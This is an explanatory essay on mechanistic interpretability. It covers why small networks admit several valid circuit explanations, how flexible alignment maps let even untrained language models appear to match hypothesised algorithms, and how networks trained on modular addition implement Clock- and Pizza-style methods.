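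Two fictional students, Alice and Bob, explain the network differently. Alice defines a₁ = h₁ − h₃, which is 1 when only the first bit is 1, and a₂ = h₂ − h₃, which is 1 when only the second bit is. Their sum is h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, so the output is 1 whenever a₁ + a₂ is greater than ½, which makes the last step an OR gate.

Bob defines b₁ = 1 − h₃, meaning "not both", and b₂ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃, meaning "at least one". Their sum is 1 + h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, so the output is 1 whenever b₁ + b₂ is greater than 1½, which makes the last step an AND gate.

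| Input | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Alice's a₁, a₂ | Bob's b₁, b₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Each student's explanation passes all 32 possible interchange interventions, because the output depends only on a₁ + a₂, or equally on b₁ + b₂. For Alice, take the base input 01 and replace a₁ with its value on 10, leaving a₂ and h₃ alone. The hidden layer becomes 1, 1, 0, a state that no real input produces. The sum is 2, so the network outputs 1, as Alice's OR gate does when both of its inputs are 1. For Bob, take the base input 00 and replace b₁ with its value on 11. Both of his variables are then 0, and the network outputs 0, as his AND gate does.

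### Harmless and incompatible explanations

Méloux and colleagues took the term identifiability from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only valid one under fixed standards. Having several valid explanations isn't always a problem, because they may differ only in their level of detail, like a count and its parity, or only in their labels, as Programs A and C did.

Some of the four formulas that passed in the second XOR network differ only in this way. One is "not both, and at least one", and another is "neither 'both' nor 'none'". The second uses "both" where the first uses "not both", and "none" where the first uses "at least one", so swapping 0 and 1 inside the network's description turns one into the other. The remaining two formulas are related in the same way, so the four formulas describe two distinct procedures.

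Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. We can check whether the algorithms differ by looking for a state map, a rule that translates the states of one into the states of the other. Alice's variables have the same values on 00 and 11, where Bob's differ, so no rule can translate her states into his. Translation in the other direction fails too, because Bob's variables have the same values on 01 and 10, where Alice's differ. The two explanations therefore differ in more than labels or level of detail.

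Even so, Alice and Bob agree about every weight and every output. They disagree only if one of them claims to have found *the* algorithm the network uses, and no experiment on the network can settle that without a further rule about what counts as a variable. It can be less troubling when two explanations share a formula and differ only in where they locate its values. In the second XOR network, either of two neurons could hold the value "at least one", perhaps because training had made a spare copy.

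### When the number grows or shrinks

When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Less than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are, if anything, too low, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

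They also tested whether noise in the training inputs would force a network into a cleaner solution.

| Average per network | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Consistent interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 |
| Algorithms with an IIA of 100% | 2.70 | 2.56 |
| Locations per algorithm | 2.84 | 3.05 |

Noise nearly halved the number of perfect circuits, but each remaining circuit had many more interpretations, so the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be chance. Training the networks to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms. Some untrained, randomly initialized networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations.

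Training a network on more tasks had a larger effect. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no significant further drop beyond four. A network with little spare capacity probably has less room for duplicates.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* followed this up with small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers again led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that push a network to use fewer weights or to keep its directions separate were only weakly linked to uniqueness, but task complexity was a strong predictor of it. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway with more and more redundant circuits.

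Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can find one and then search for another. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a task where it reads a sentence about two people and must name the one who receives something. They looked for small sets of connections that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, and penalized each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both scored 100% but shared only 96 connections. The researchers also found a set of just three connections, and could still find another good set after excluding any one of the three.

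This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-2 normally solves the task in two separate ways. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first set, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the other connections interfere when the first set is missing. A search over some 32,000 connections might also find a combination that can do the task but plays little part in ordinary runs.

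The variety looks less harmful in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Researchers varied the inputs in a controlled way in Pythia models, openly available language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their search method returned circuits with different structures for different types of input, but the circuits were functionally interchangeable, so the researchers call the apparent specialization a phantom. On this reading, the method picks one of several equivalent circuits each time.

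### Accepting several explanations, or tightening the rules

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want to predict or control a network, since any explanation that lets them do so would be enough. They think the ambiguity remains a problem if people want to understand the network.

Explanations that predict a network's outputs equally well on the tested inputs may not be interchangeable on others, as the blog post *How far can observation take us* shows. Its experiments use XOR networks with two hidden layers of two neurons each, in which several circuits are right on all four standard inputs. After training with plenty of noise, the two best circuits also behaved much like the full network on unusual inputs, such as 0 and 10 in place of 0 and 1. After training with almost no noise, the two best circuits behaved very differently away from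 the standard inputs. One coped better with noise, and the other with stretched inputs.

Circuits are similarly limited as a guide to controlling a network. In *Poking and editing the circuits*, a later post in the same series, the experimenter changed neurons that the two leading circuits left out. Setting them to ordinary values had little effect, but extreme values disrupted the full network's answers in ways that none of the circuits predicted. Someone who uses a circuit diagram to edit a network therefore needs to know under what conditions the rest of the network can be ignored.

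We can sometimes choose between explanations by adding stricter rules. In the hand-built XOR network, we can require each variable to have its own neurons. Bob's explanation passes if h₃ holds "not both" and h₁ and h₂ together hold "at least one". Alice's fails because her first variable needs h₁ and one other neuron to record that only the first bit is 1, her second needs h₂ and one other neuron, and there are only three neurons to share. But Méloux and colleagues already included this rule in their tests, and both of their candidate formulas passed in the trained network. More flexible state maps make the problem worse because they allow more algorithms.

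Another post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, describes a test that treats a circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its surroundings. The experimenter runs the network once with the right input and once with a changed input, then transplants either part from one run into the other. Several circuits tied on whether they could produce the right answer and whether the answer depended on them. Only one scored best when the test measured whether the surroundings could restore the answer without the circuit and whether disturbing the surroundings would spoil the answer. This determined which neurons to keep, but several ways of connecting those neurons still scored the same.

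*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four meanings of "smallest circuit" using a toy network that combines five components, v₁ to v₅, by XOR. The values of v₂ and v₃ always cancel, as do those of v₄ and v₅, so v₁ alone gives the right answer. Suppose a researcher starts with v₁, v₂ and v₃ and removes one component at a time. If v₂ and v₃ are sometimes 1, removing either alone breaks the circuit, so the researcher stops at three components, although removing both would have worked. Finding the circuit with the fewest components requires trying combinations of components, and even then two circuits can tie for size.

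Researchers can also make a weaker claim, such as "at most three hidden units are enough", which can be true of a network even if several different groups of three would do. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks on running parity, and all reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carried the parity, meaning that swapping the group's activations changed the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

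He and colleagues also worked out when a finite number of experiments can establish such a claim. Let D* be the average information per trial that separates the real network from the most similar network for which the claim is false, using the best available mix of experiments. If the acceptable chance of a wrong certificate is α, a reliable test needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. For a 5% chance of error and a D* of 0.01, that is about 300. If D* is 0, no number of trials is enough. The paper gives an example with two noisy parity systems, one with loops and one without, that have identical input-output behaviour at a chosen delay. Tests of inputs and outputs at that delay can never tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the researchers used interventions to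 certify 220 of 223 claims about circuits. None of this would help to choose between Alice and Bob, because both describe the same network.

### A replacement layer that memorizes

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) studies a case where the original mechanism is known, unlike the XOR networks, where nobody knew in advance which explanation was right. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic often replace a layer of a language model with a transcoder, a new layer trained to predict the old layer's output from its input while keeping only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. People find these features easier to interpret than the original neurons, but the new layer may produce the right outputs in a different way from the old one.

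The original layer in the toy model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It does this with two ReLU neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.7, the first neuron gives 0, the second gives 0.7, and the sum is 0.7. Most of the training inputs are random lists of numbers between −1 and 1, in which many of the numbers are 0. On this data, the transcoder learned almost exactly the same features as the original layer.

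Olah then repeated one input in the training data, a list *p* with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When *p* made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that detects *p* and outputs the whole answer at once. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The original layer treats every number separately and has no such feature.

We can see the difference with a simplified version. Let the special feature have the value

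f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and add f to each of the first three outputs. On *p* the sum is 3, so f is 1 and the outputs are 1, 1, 1, which is correct. The original method would need three active features for the same answer, so a training procedure that rewards few active features favours the shortcut. Now change the first number from 1 to 0.9. The correct outputs are 0.9, 1, 1. But f drops to 0.9, and if no other feature is active, the transcoder outputs 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. The shortcut makes the second and third outputs depend on the first input.

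This kind of memorization requires both a repeated input in the data and training that rewards sparse activity. When Olah varied both, their product determined whether datapoint features appeared. A datapoint feature isn't always a mistake, because a real language model may itself have memorized a particular text. Seeing one in a transcoder therefore doesn't show whether the memorization comes from the model or from the replacement.

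Olah's proposed remedy compares how the two layers respond to small changes. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At *p*, the first three rows and columns of the original layer's table have 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. In our simplified transcoder, all nine of those entries are 1. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two tables, the datapoint feature disappeared, although some of the remaining features were still slightly off. The full table for a large layer would take a great deal of computation, so the method compares the layers' responses to random small changes.

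Olah describes these results as preliminary and has low confidence in them. A transcoder could exploit the training objective by using barely active features with large weights, which affect the Jacobian but add little to the sparsity penalty. An exact match may also be undesirable in a real language model. Such models seem to store more features than they have neurons, so one neuron helps to represent several features, and some of the small entries in the table are side effects of this sharing.

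## Untrained language models that match a hypothesised algorithm

Requiring each variable to have its own neurons still left thousands of valid explanations for some small networks, and it is too strict for networks that spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore often transform the activations before looking for the variables. A learned transformation of this kind is called an alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network matches any algorithm for its task. In the same paper's experiments, untrained language models with random weights scored 100% on the usual test for such a match.

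### Searching for variables in transformed activations

The AND network whose hidden numbers hold its two input bits rotated by 20 degrees is a simple case. An experimenter wants to replace the first bit of the base input (0, 1) with the first bit of the source input (1, 0). The hidden numbers are about (0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.94, −0.34) on the source. Copying the first hidden number from the source to the base gives (0.94, 0.94), which rotates back to "bits" of about 0.56 and 1.20 and so matches no input. The replacement works if the experimenter instead rotates both pairs back to (0, 1) and (1, 0), replaces the first bit to get (1, 1), and rotates that forward to about (1.28, 0.60). The network then outputs 1, as AND requires.

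The general procedure has the same three steps. The experimenter applies the alignment map φ to the activations on the base and source inputs, replaces the base coordinates that represent the variable with the corresponding source coordinates, and applies the inverse map φ⁻¹ to the result. The map has to be invertible, or the last step would not always be defined.

For a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and other researchers introduced, learns it from examples. The experimenter picks a candidate algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of coordinates that each variable may occupy. For many random pairs of base and source, the algorithm supplies the answer that should follow a swap. Training then adjusts only φ until the network gives those answers after the same swaps. The score is the interchange-intervention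 accuracy (IIA) on pairs that were not used in training. Training optimises φ only to make the outputs agree and does not check what the chosen coordinates hold.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* compares three families of maps. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so each variable has to occupy individual neurons. A linear map can rotate or reflect the space of activations. The non-linear maps are small reversible neural networks, which can be made more powerful by adding layers or widening them.

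### Any network, any algorithm

The theorem needs five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead the network to give it.
- The network is large enough to set aside one neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
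- The network solves the task.

If these conditions hold, then for any algorithm that also solves the task, there is an alignment map under which the network and the algorithm agree after every interchange intervention, even when several are made at once.

Parity shows how the proof works. A network could, like Program D, only recognise which of the eight three-bit inputs it has received, and store this in two activations. Program D scored only 50% when the candidate variable was the parity after two bits. To raise the score, we number the inputs from 0 to 7 in binary, so that 100 is 4 and 111 is 7. We then choose a φ that maps the activations for input 4 to the pair (4, 4), those for input 7 to (7, 7), and so on. Either number in a pair now identifies the whole input. The first number can therefore stand for the parity after two bits, because the input determines that parity, and the second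 number is spare.

| Pair | Where it comes from | Parity after two bits, from the first number | Third bit, from the second number | Answer the algorithm gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | input 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 4) | input 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (4, 7) | base 111 with the first number from 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No input produces the pair (4, 7), so φ does not yet match it to any activations, and whoever builds the map can choose them. The algorithm's answer for this swap is 0, so they choose activations on which the network outputs 0. For each of the 56 mixed pairs, they choose separate activations that no input produces and that give the algorithm's answer. The network now agrees with the algorithm on all 64 swaps, although it never computes the parity of two bits. The look-up table supplied that parity, and the choice of activations for the mixed pairs produced the right answers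 after a swap.

The full proof extends this to infinitely many inputs and to several layers. The inputs and their mixtures are countable, but uncountably many activations lead to any given answer, so there are always unused ones left for the map. The spare neuron in each layer keeps the values of earlier variables available to later ones.

Putnam's argument about the rock has the same structure. It requires that the rock's states never repeat, and the theorem requires that different inputs never produce the same activations. In both cases the observer then builds the algorithm into the map. Chalmers objected that Putnam matched only a single run, but that objection does not apply here, because the map gives the right result for every input and every swap. The theorem is closer to Chalmers's own example of a device that keeps a complete record of its inputs and can be said to implement any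 automaton with the same outputs.

The conditions are realistic for language models. Ignoring numerical rounding, the researchers prove that a transformer with random weights keeps all inputs distinct with probability 1. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The condition that every answer remains reachable can fail in theory when the last layer is too narrow for a large vocabulary, but it seems to hold in practice.

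The theorem doesn't show that training on a limited number of examples could find such a map. The researchers call the map a form of extreme overfitting, because building it requires perfect knowledge of both the network and the algorithm.

### Networks that had learned nothing

To see what a training procedure can find, the researchers began with the equality task from the XNOR circuit, but used lists of four numbers instead of single bits. The task is to judge whether two pairs show the same relation. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and answered correctly more than 99% of the time.

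With linear maps, the algorithm that computes the two comparisons separately matched the early layers well, but its IIA fell substantially in the third layer. These results alone would suggest that the comparisons are easy to locate early on and are then combined into something else. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. The most complex map reached an IIA above 80% even on a network with random weights.

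No map worked for one candidate algorithm, which copies the first list into a variable and then works out the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50%. The researchers attributed this to the limited size of their maps. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 pairs got more than 99% of them right, but when it was trained on 1,280,000, its accuracy stayed at or below 55% even on the training pairs. Apparently it could memorize a short list of swaps but was too small to store the enormous table that the theorem describes.

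The second task used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences like those in the GPT-2 experiment. The model has to name the person who receives something. If a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, and Kristi is giving, the answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other name.

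Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned to do this. Yet the non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and IIA was perfect for all four when their weights were still random. The small models scored somewhat lower after full training than before it. The researchers suspect that these models' activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which made it harder for the map to recover the necessary information.

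The theorem does not cover models that fail the task, so it alone cannot explain these scores. Because the map is reversible, swapping a sentence with itself changes nothing, and an untrained model still gives its usual answer, which is no better than a guess. Random pairs rarely contain the same sentence twice. In the other pairs, the map can extract both sentences from the activations and set the activations to whatever values make the remaining layers output the right name. A perfect score for an untrained model therefore reflects what the map can compute.

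Training did reduce how complex a map had to be to reach near-perfect IIA. The largest model began to do the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers reached near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training started. Maps with one or two layers reached it only as training went on. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The researchers were drawn to judging a candidate algorithm by the simplest map that works, but could not justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so a linear map may learn part of the task. Earlier research on probes faced the same trade-off between complexity and accuracy and never settled it.

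### Maps that must work on new inputs

A map that has memorised its examples should fail on new ones, so one remedy is to require that it generalise. In the naming task, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When the researchers used completely different names to train and test the maps on the 410-million-parameter model, even complex maps failed on the version with random weights. On the trained version, non-linear maps were still perfect and linear maps did reasonably well.

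Geiger and colleagues argue that the dispute over which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalization and prediction. They are partly concerned that a lax rule for maps also allows too many claims about what a system represents, because people infer what an internal state means from its causal role.

The experiment with names supports them, but it also shows that "new" needs careful definition, because an experimenter who had tested only new sentences would have credited the untrained model with the algorithm. Testing generalisation also doesn't always distinguish between candidate algorithms for a trained network. In another experiment, the task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R each say whether two lists are equal. One candidate computes the two bracketed terms. The other computes Q and "P or R", using the equivalent formula "Q and (P or R)". With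 linear maps, the second candidate scored higher in the later layers, where the first fell towards 50%. With non-linear maps, both candidates scored nearly perfectly in every layer on pairs not used in training.

### Spurious features under linear maps

Allowing only linear maps relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store each variable along a direction, or in a flat subspace, of their activations. Much interpretability research assumes this, but there are known exceptions, such as language models that arrange the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear rule may therefore miss variables that a network uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that it also lets in some variables that the network does not use.

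Their thought experiment starts with an ordinary English language model in which a direction controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". It then adds a neuron that records the grammatical gender of the subject but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose the gender neuron is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". The verb direction is −0.5 for both because both are singular, and the model writes "are" only when that value is above 0.

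| | Gender neuron | Verb direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| The woman | +1 | −0.5 | is |
| The man, after the swap | 0 | +0.5 | are |

Suppose an alignment map picks out the diagonal between the two directions, at 45 degrees to each. Along it, "the man" has the value (−1 − 0.5)/√2 ≈ −1.06 and "the woman" has (1 − 0.5)/√2 ≈ 0.35. Putting the woman's value into the man's sentence moves the activations by 1.41 along the diagonal, which adds 1 to the value along each of the two directions. The value along the verb direction rises from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model writes "are". An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues call such a diagonal a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that affects the output.

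They prove when an invertible linear map can do this. Suppose the activations of the two classes of input lie at least δ_disc on either side of 0 along the separating direction, and that pushing them more than δ_steer to either side of 0 along the steering direction fixes the output. A swap between classes has a difference of at least 2δ_disc to work with. In the worst case it has to carry the activations from a distance ε_max on the wrong side to δ_steer on the right side, so the map must amplify the difference by at least (ε_max + δ_steer)/(2δ_disc). But the map also amplifies differences within a class, which can be as large as ε_spread, and these must not push any activations past a threshold. If ε_gap is the smallest distance between any activations and a steering threshold, both demands can be met when

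ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc).

So the classes have to be compact and far apart, and the two directions must not coincide. Sutter and colleagues expect many pairs of unrelated properties to qualify, because activations tend to cluster by the properties of the input. They also prove a version for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

The experiments used a slightly looser family of maps than rotations. Each map rotates the activations and then applies any invertible linear change to two of the resulting coordinates. In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number, with strong effects on test sentences held out from training. Rotations alone had weaker and less consistent effects.

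The second experiment matters more because, unlike the first, it tests an algorithm that someone might seriously propose. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods included the proposal that language models hold such a carry variable too. To test for it, an experimenter can replace the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0. The model should then answer 81 instead of 91. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. Experimenters had failed to find the carry in it using rotations, but with the looser maps they found something that passed the test.

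Sutter and colleagues then moved the activations to many points in the two-dimensional plane the map had found, and recorded the model's answer at each point. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the answers changed along the other. When they did the same for a variable that the Pythia model does use, whether the subject is singular or plural, the inputs already lay in the regions that matched their outputs. When they deleted the plane from Llama's activations, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%. Language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence but not proof that the model does its additions without the plane. The deletion test also can't rule out that the model holds a carry in some non-linear form.

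With other maps, the same carry signal could also be connected to outputs unrelated to carrying, and it changed the answer by amounts other than 10. Testing on held-out inputs does not catch these cases, because the two directions keep their properties on new inputs. Deleting the supposed variable, or checking whether ordinary inputs already lie where their outputs require, provides information that IIA does not.

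### Neurons as the natural variables

A researcher can avoid such false connections by copying whole neurons from one input to another without transforming the activations. Each neuron then takes a value that it has on a real input, and a difference in one neuron cannot alter the value copied into another. In the example with the man and the woman, copying both numbers leaves the verb direction at −0.5 and the verb at "is".

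Critics often object that individual neurons make poor variables. For example, one neuron in a well-known vision network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the equality-task experiments, the identity map, which leaves neurons unchanged, generally had the lowest scores.

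*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) challenges part of this objection. It shows that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, and it uses those neurons directly to trace circuits that affect the model's behaviour. This result makes neurons more attractive as variables, but it does not cover every place a variable might be. The maps that produced the parasite features worked on the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds to. No non-linear rule acts on its entries one by one, so there is less reason to treat individual entries as variables. Even where neurons are the right units, many explanations can fit the same neurons, as the small XOR networks show.

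Wentworth's blog post *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* rejects neurons and directions as starting points. Anyone can rewrite a layer's activations in other coordinates, such as a rotated set or angles and distances, and undo the change at the start of the next layer without affecting the network's behaviour. Wentworth therefore argues that a good interpretability tool should find the same structure whichever coordinates are used.

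Some structure survives any such change. If a layer with 512 numbers affects the next one only through a summary of 22 numbers, that remains true after any reversible change of coordinates. Relabelling a function's inputs and outputs also preserves how many inputs share each output. Suppose one function on the numbers 1 to 5 sends three of them to one value and two to another, while a second function splits them four and one. Relabelling cannot turn one function into the other.

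But Wentworth doubts that this is enough for interpretability. If any coordinates are allowed, some will always make the layers look sparse, so finding sparsity gives no information. Unrestricted alignment maps have a similar problem, and Wentworth's answer is also to restrict the coordinates. The restriction might come from the data, since neighbouring pixels of an image belong together, or from the training process. Wentworth finds it most promising to rule out coordinates that are sensitive to small changes in the weights. This would probably exclude the maps in the proof of the theorem, because a small change in the weights changes every activation and breaks the table that the map relies on.

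In the comments, a reader replies that the network's design already favours neurons, since functions like ReLU act on each neuron separately. Wentworth agrees that this favours neurons over rotated coordinates, but thinks the argument is no longer enough once non-linear coordinates are allowed. Wentworth's point about sparsity is a weaker objection to the result on neurons, however, because sparse coordinates mean little if somebody searched for them, but the architecture fixed the neurons before anyone measured their sparsity.

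### Blocks of coordinates

There may be a middle ground between using single neurons and allowing any change of coordinates. A concept could occupy a block of several coordinates, and the arrangement inside the block might not matter. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) works out which changes of coordinates are safe in this case. It starts from a system in which each concept already has its own block, and setting a block sets the concept.

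Their theorem identifies exactly which changes preserve every such arrangement. Any reversible change within a block does, and coordinates can also move to new positions as long as the observer keeps track of which block they belong to.

Two bits, x₁ and x₂, each stored in its own block, can be replaced with y₁, which is 1 if the two bits differ, and y₂, which equals x₂. The change is reversible, but reading x₁ now requires both y₁ and y₂. To set x₁ to 0, the experimenter must copy y₂ into y₁ instead of setting a block to a constant. The translation that made an unused comparison look like a working part of the three-gate circuit mixed two variables in the same way.

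A change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular set of concepts. Suppose the first concept is whether x₁ and x₂ differ, and the second is whether x₃ and x₄ differ. Flipping both x₁ and x₂ whenever x₃ is 1 mixes the blocks but leaves both concepts unchanged.

Zaghw and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two known concepts. They used autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a short code and reconstruct it from the code. Each code had two blocks of two numbers. Five of the eleven autoencoders reconstructed the data well enough to keep. The researchers changed a concept by editing a block in one of these five, then translated the edit, block by block, into the other four. The edited outputs had a normalized error of at most 0.012 against the exact result, compared with about 0.008 for reconstruction without an edit.

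The theorem allows an observer to treat an entire layer as one block, and within that block it permits the arbitrary maps that let untrained models pass. Its guarantee therefore depends on starting with the right blocks. Zaghw and colleagues take the blocks and their concepts as given. In their experiment, they built the two blocks into the autoencoders and used labelled examples to match the blocks to the concepts.

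## Networks that learn modular addition: two algorithms or one

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 equals 2 modulo 12. In general, (a + b) mod *n* is the remainder when a + b is divided by *n*. Two-bit parity is the case where *n* is 2. Interpretability researchers often study modular addition because its mathematics is completely understood, and because networks that learn it often store numbers in a pattern that researchers can see without training an alignment map. Researchers have still disagreed about whether these networks use one algorithm or two.

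Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. Some of the networks seemed to use a previously described method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, and others a new one, which they call the Pizza. In two 2025 papers, an overlapping group of researchers argued that the networks all use versions of the same algorithm.

### Two ways to add 5 and 9

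Both methods begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The network learns an embedding for each number, and in some plane of the embedding space the number *a* is at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 360° × *k*/*n* and the whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. With *n* = 12 and *k* = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart. The number 5 is at 150°, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5), and 9 is at 270°, with coordinates (0, −1).

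The Clock adds the angles. 150° + 270° is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. The network holds coordinates and not angles, so it has to use the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

For 150° and 270° these give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the coordinates of the point at 60°. The network then gives every candidate answer *c* a score and outputs the candidate with the highest one. The Clock's score is

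cos(w(a + b − c)).

In the example, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the far side of the circle, scores −1.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. The midpoint of the points for 5 and 9 is (−0.43, −0.25), which is at an angle of 210° and a distance of 0.5 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, so the answer is 2.

The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same answer can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. All pairs that add to 2 modulo 12 have midpoints on one line through the centre, at 30° in one direction and 210° in the other. Doubling either angle gives 60°. The points closer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices of the disc, which explains the method's name.

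The Pizza's score for a candidate is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The Clock has no such factor.

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Pizza score for 2 | Clock score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 30° | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 30° | 0.87 | 1 |
| 11 and 3 | 30° | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 and 4 | none (centre) | 0 | 1 |
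| 9 and 5 | 210° | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 and 6 | 210° | 0.87 | 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 210° | 1 | 1 |

The two methods also need different arithmetic. The Clock multiplies coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, can do this because it multiplies what it moves by weights that also depend on the input. The Pizza needs only sums and absolute values, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues use the approximation

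|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

to show how absolute values can double an angle. For 5 and 9, one such difference gives 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18, and a similar one for the other coordinate gives 0.35. The point (0.18, 0.35) lies at about 63°, close enough to 60° for the network to choose 2.

In a trained network, many neurons share this work. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied a Pizza network with 512 neurons. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, and its output weights add most to the score of the candidate at twice that angle. A neuron that responds most strongly to midpoints at 210°, for example, adds most to the score of the number at 60°. If there were infinitely many neurons with these directions spread evenly around the circle, their total would be an integral exactly proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The network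 approximates the integral with one rectangle per neuron. Yip and colleagues found the same pattern in another 150 transformers.

### Pairs on opposite sides of the circle

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. Modulo 12, the midpoint of 4 and 10 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 2 and 8. When the modulus is 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite because 59 is odd, but for the most nearly opposite pairs the correct answer scores only about 0.03.

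A network can get around this by using several circles with different frequencies, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only selected circles in the embeddings. With one circle, their Pizza network was right on only 32.8% of pairs, failing at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. The Clock network's accuracy on a single circle did not depend on a − b, and with three circles it reached 100%.

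The Pizza network had a second remedy. Each of its three main circles had a companion with twice the frequency. On a companion circle for the 12-hour clock, 4 and 10 both move to 240°, so their midpoint is as far from the centre as possible. The network reverses the sign of the companion's output, which gives the opposite point, 60°, the position of 2 on the original clock. With all six circles, the Pizza network was right on every pair.

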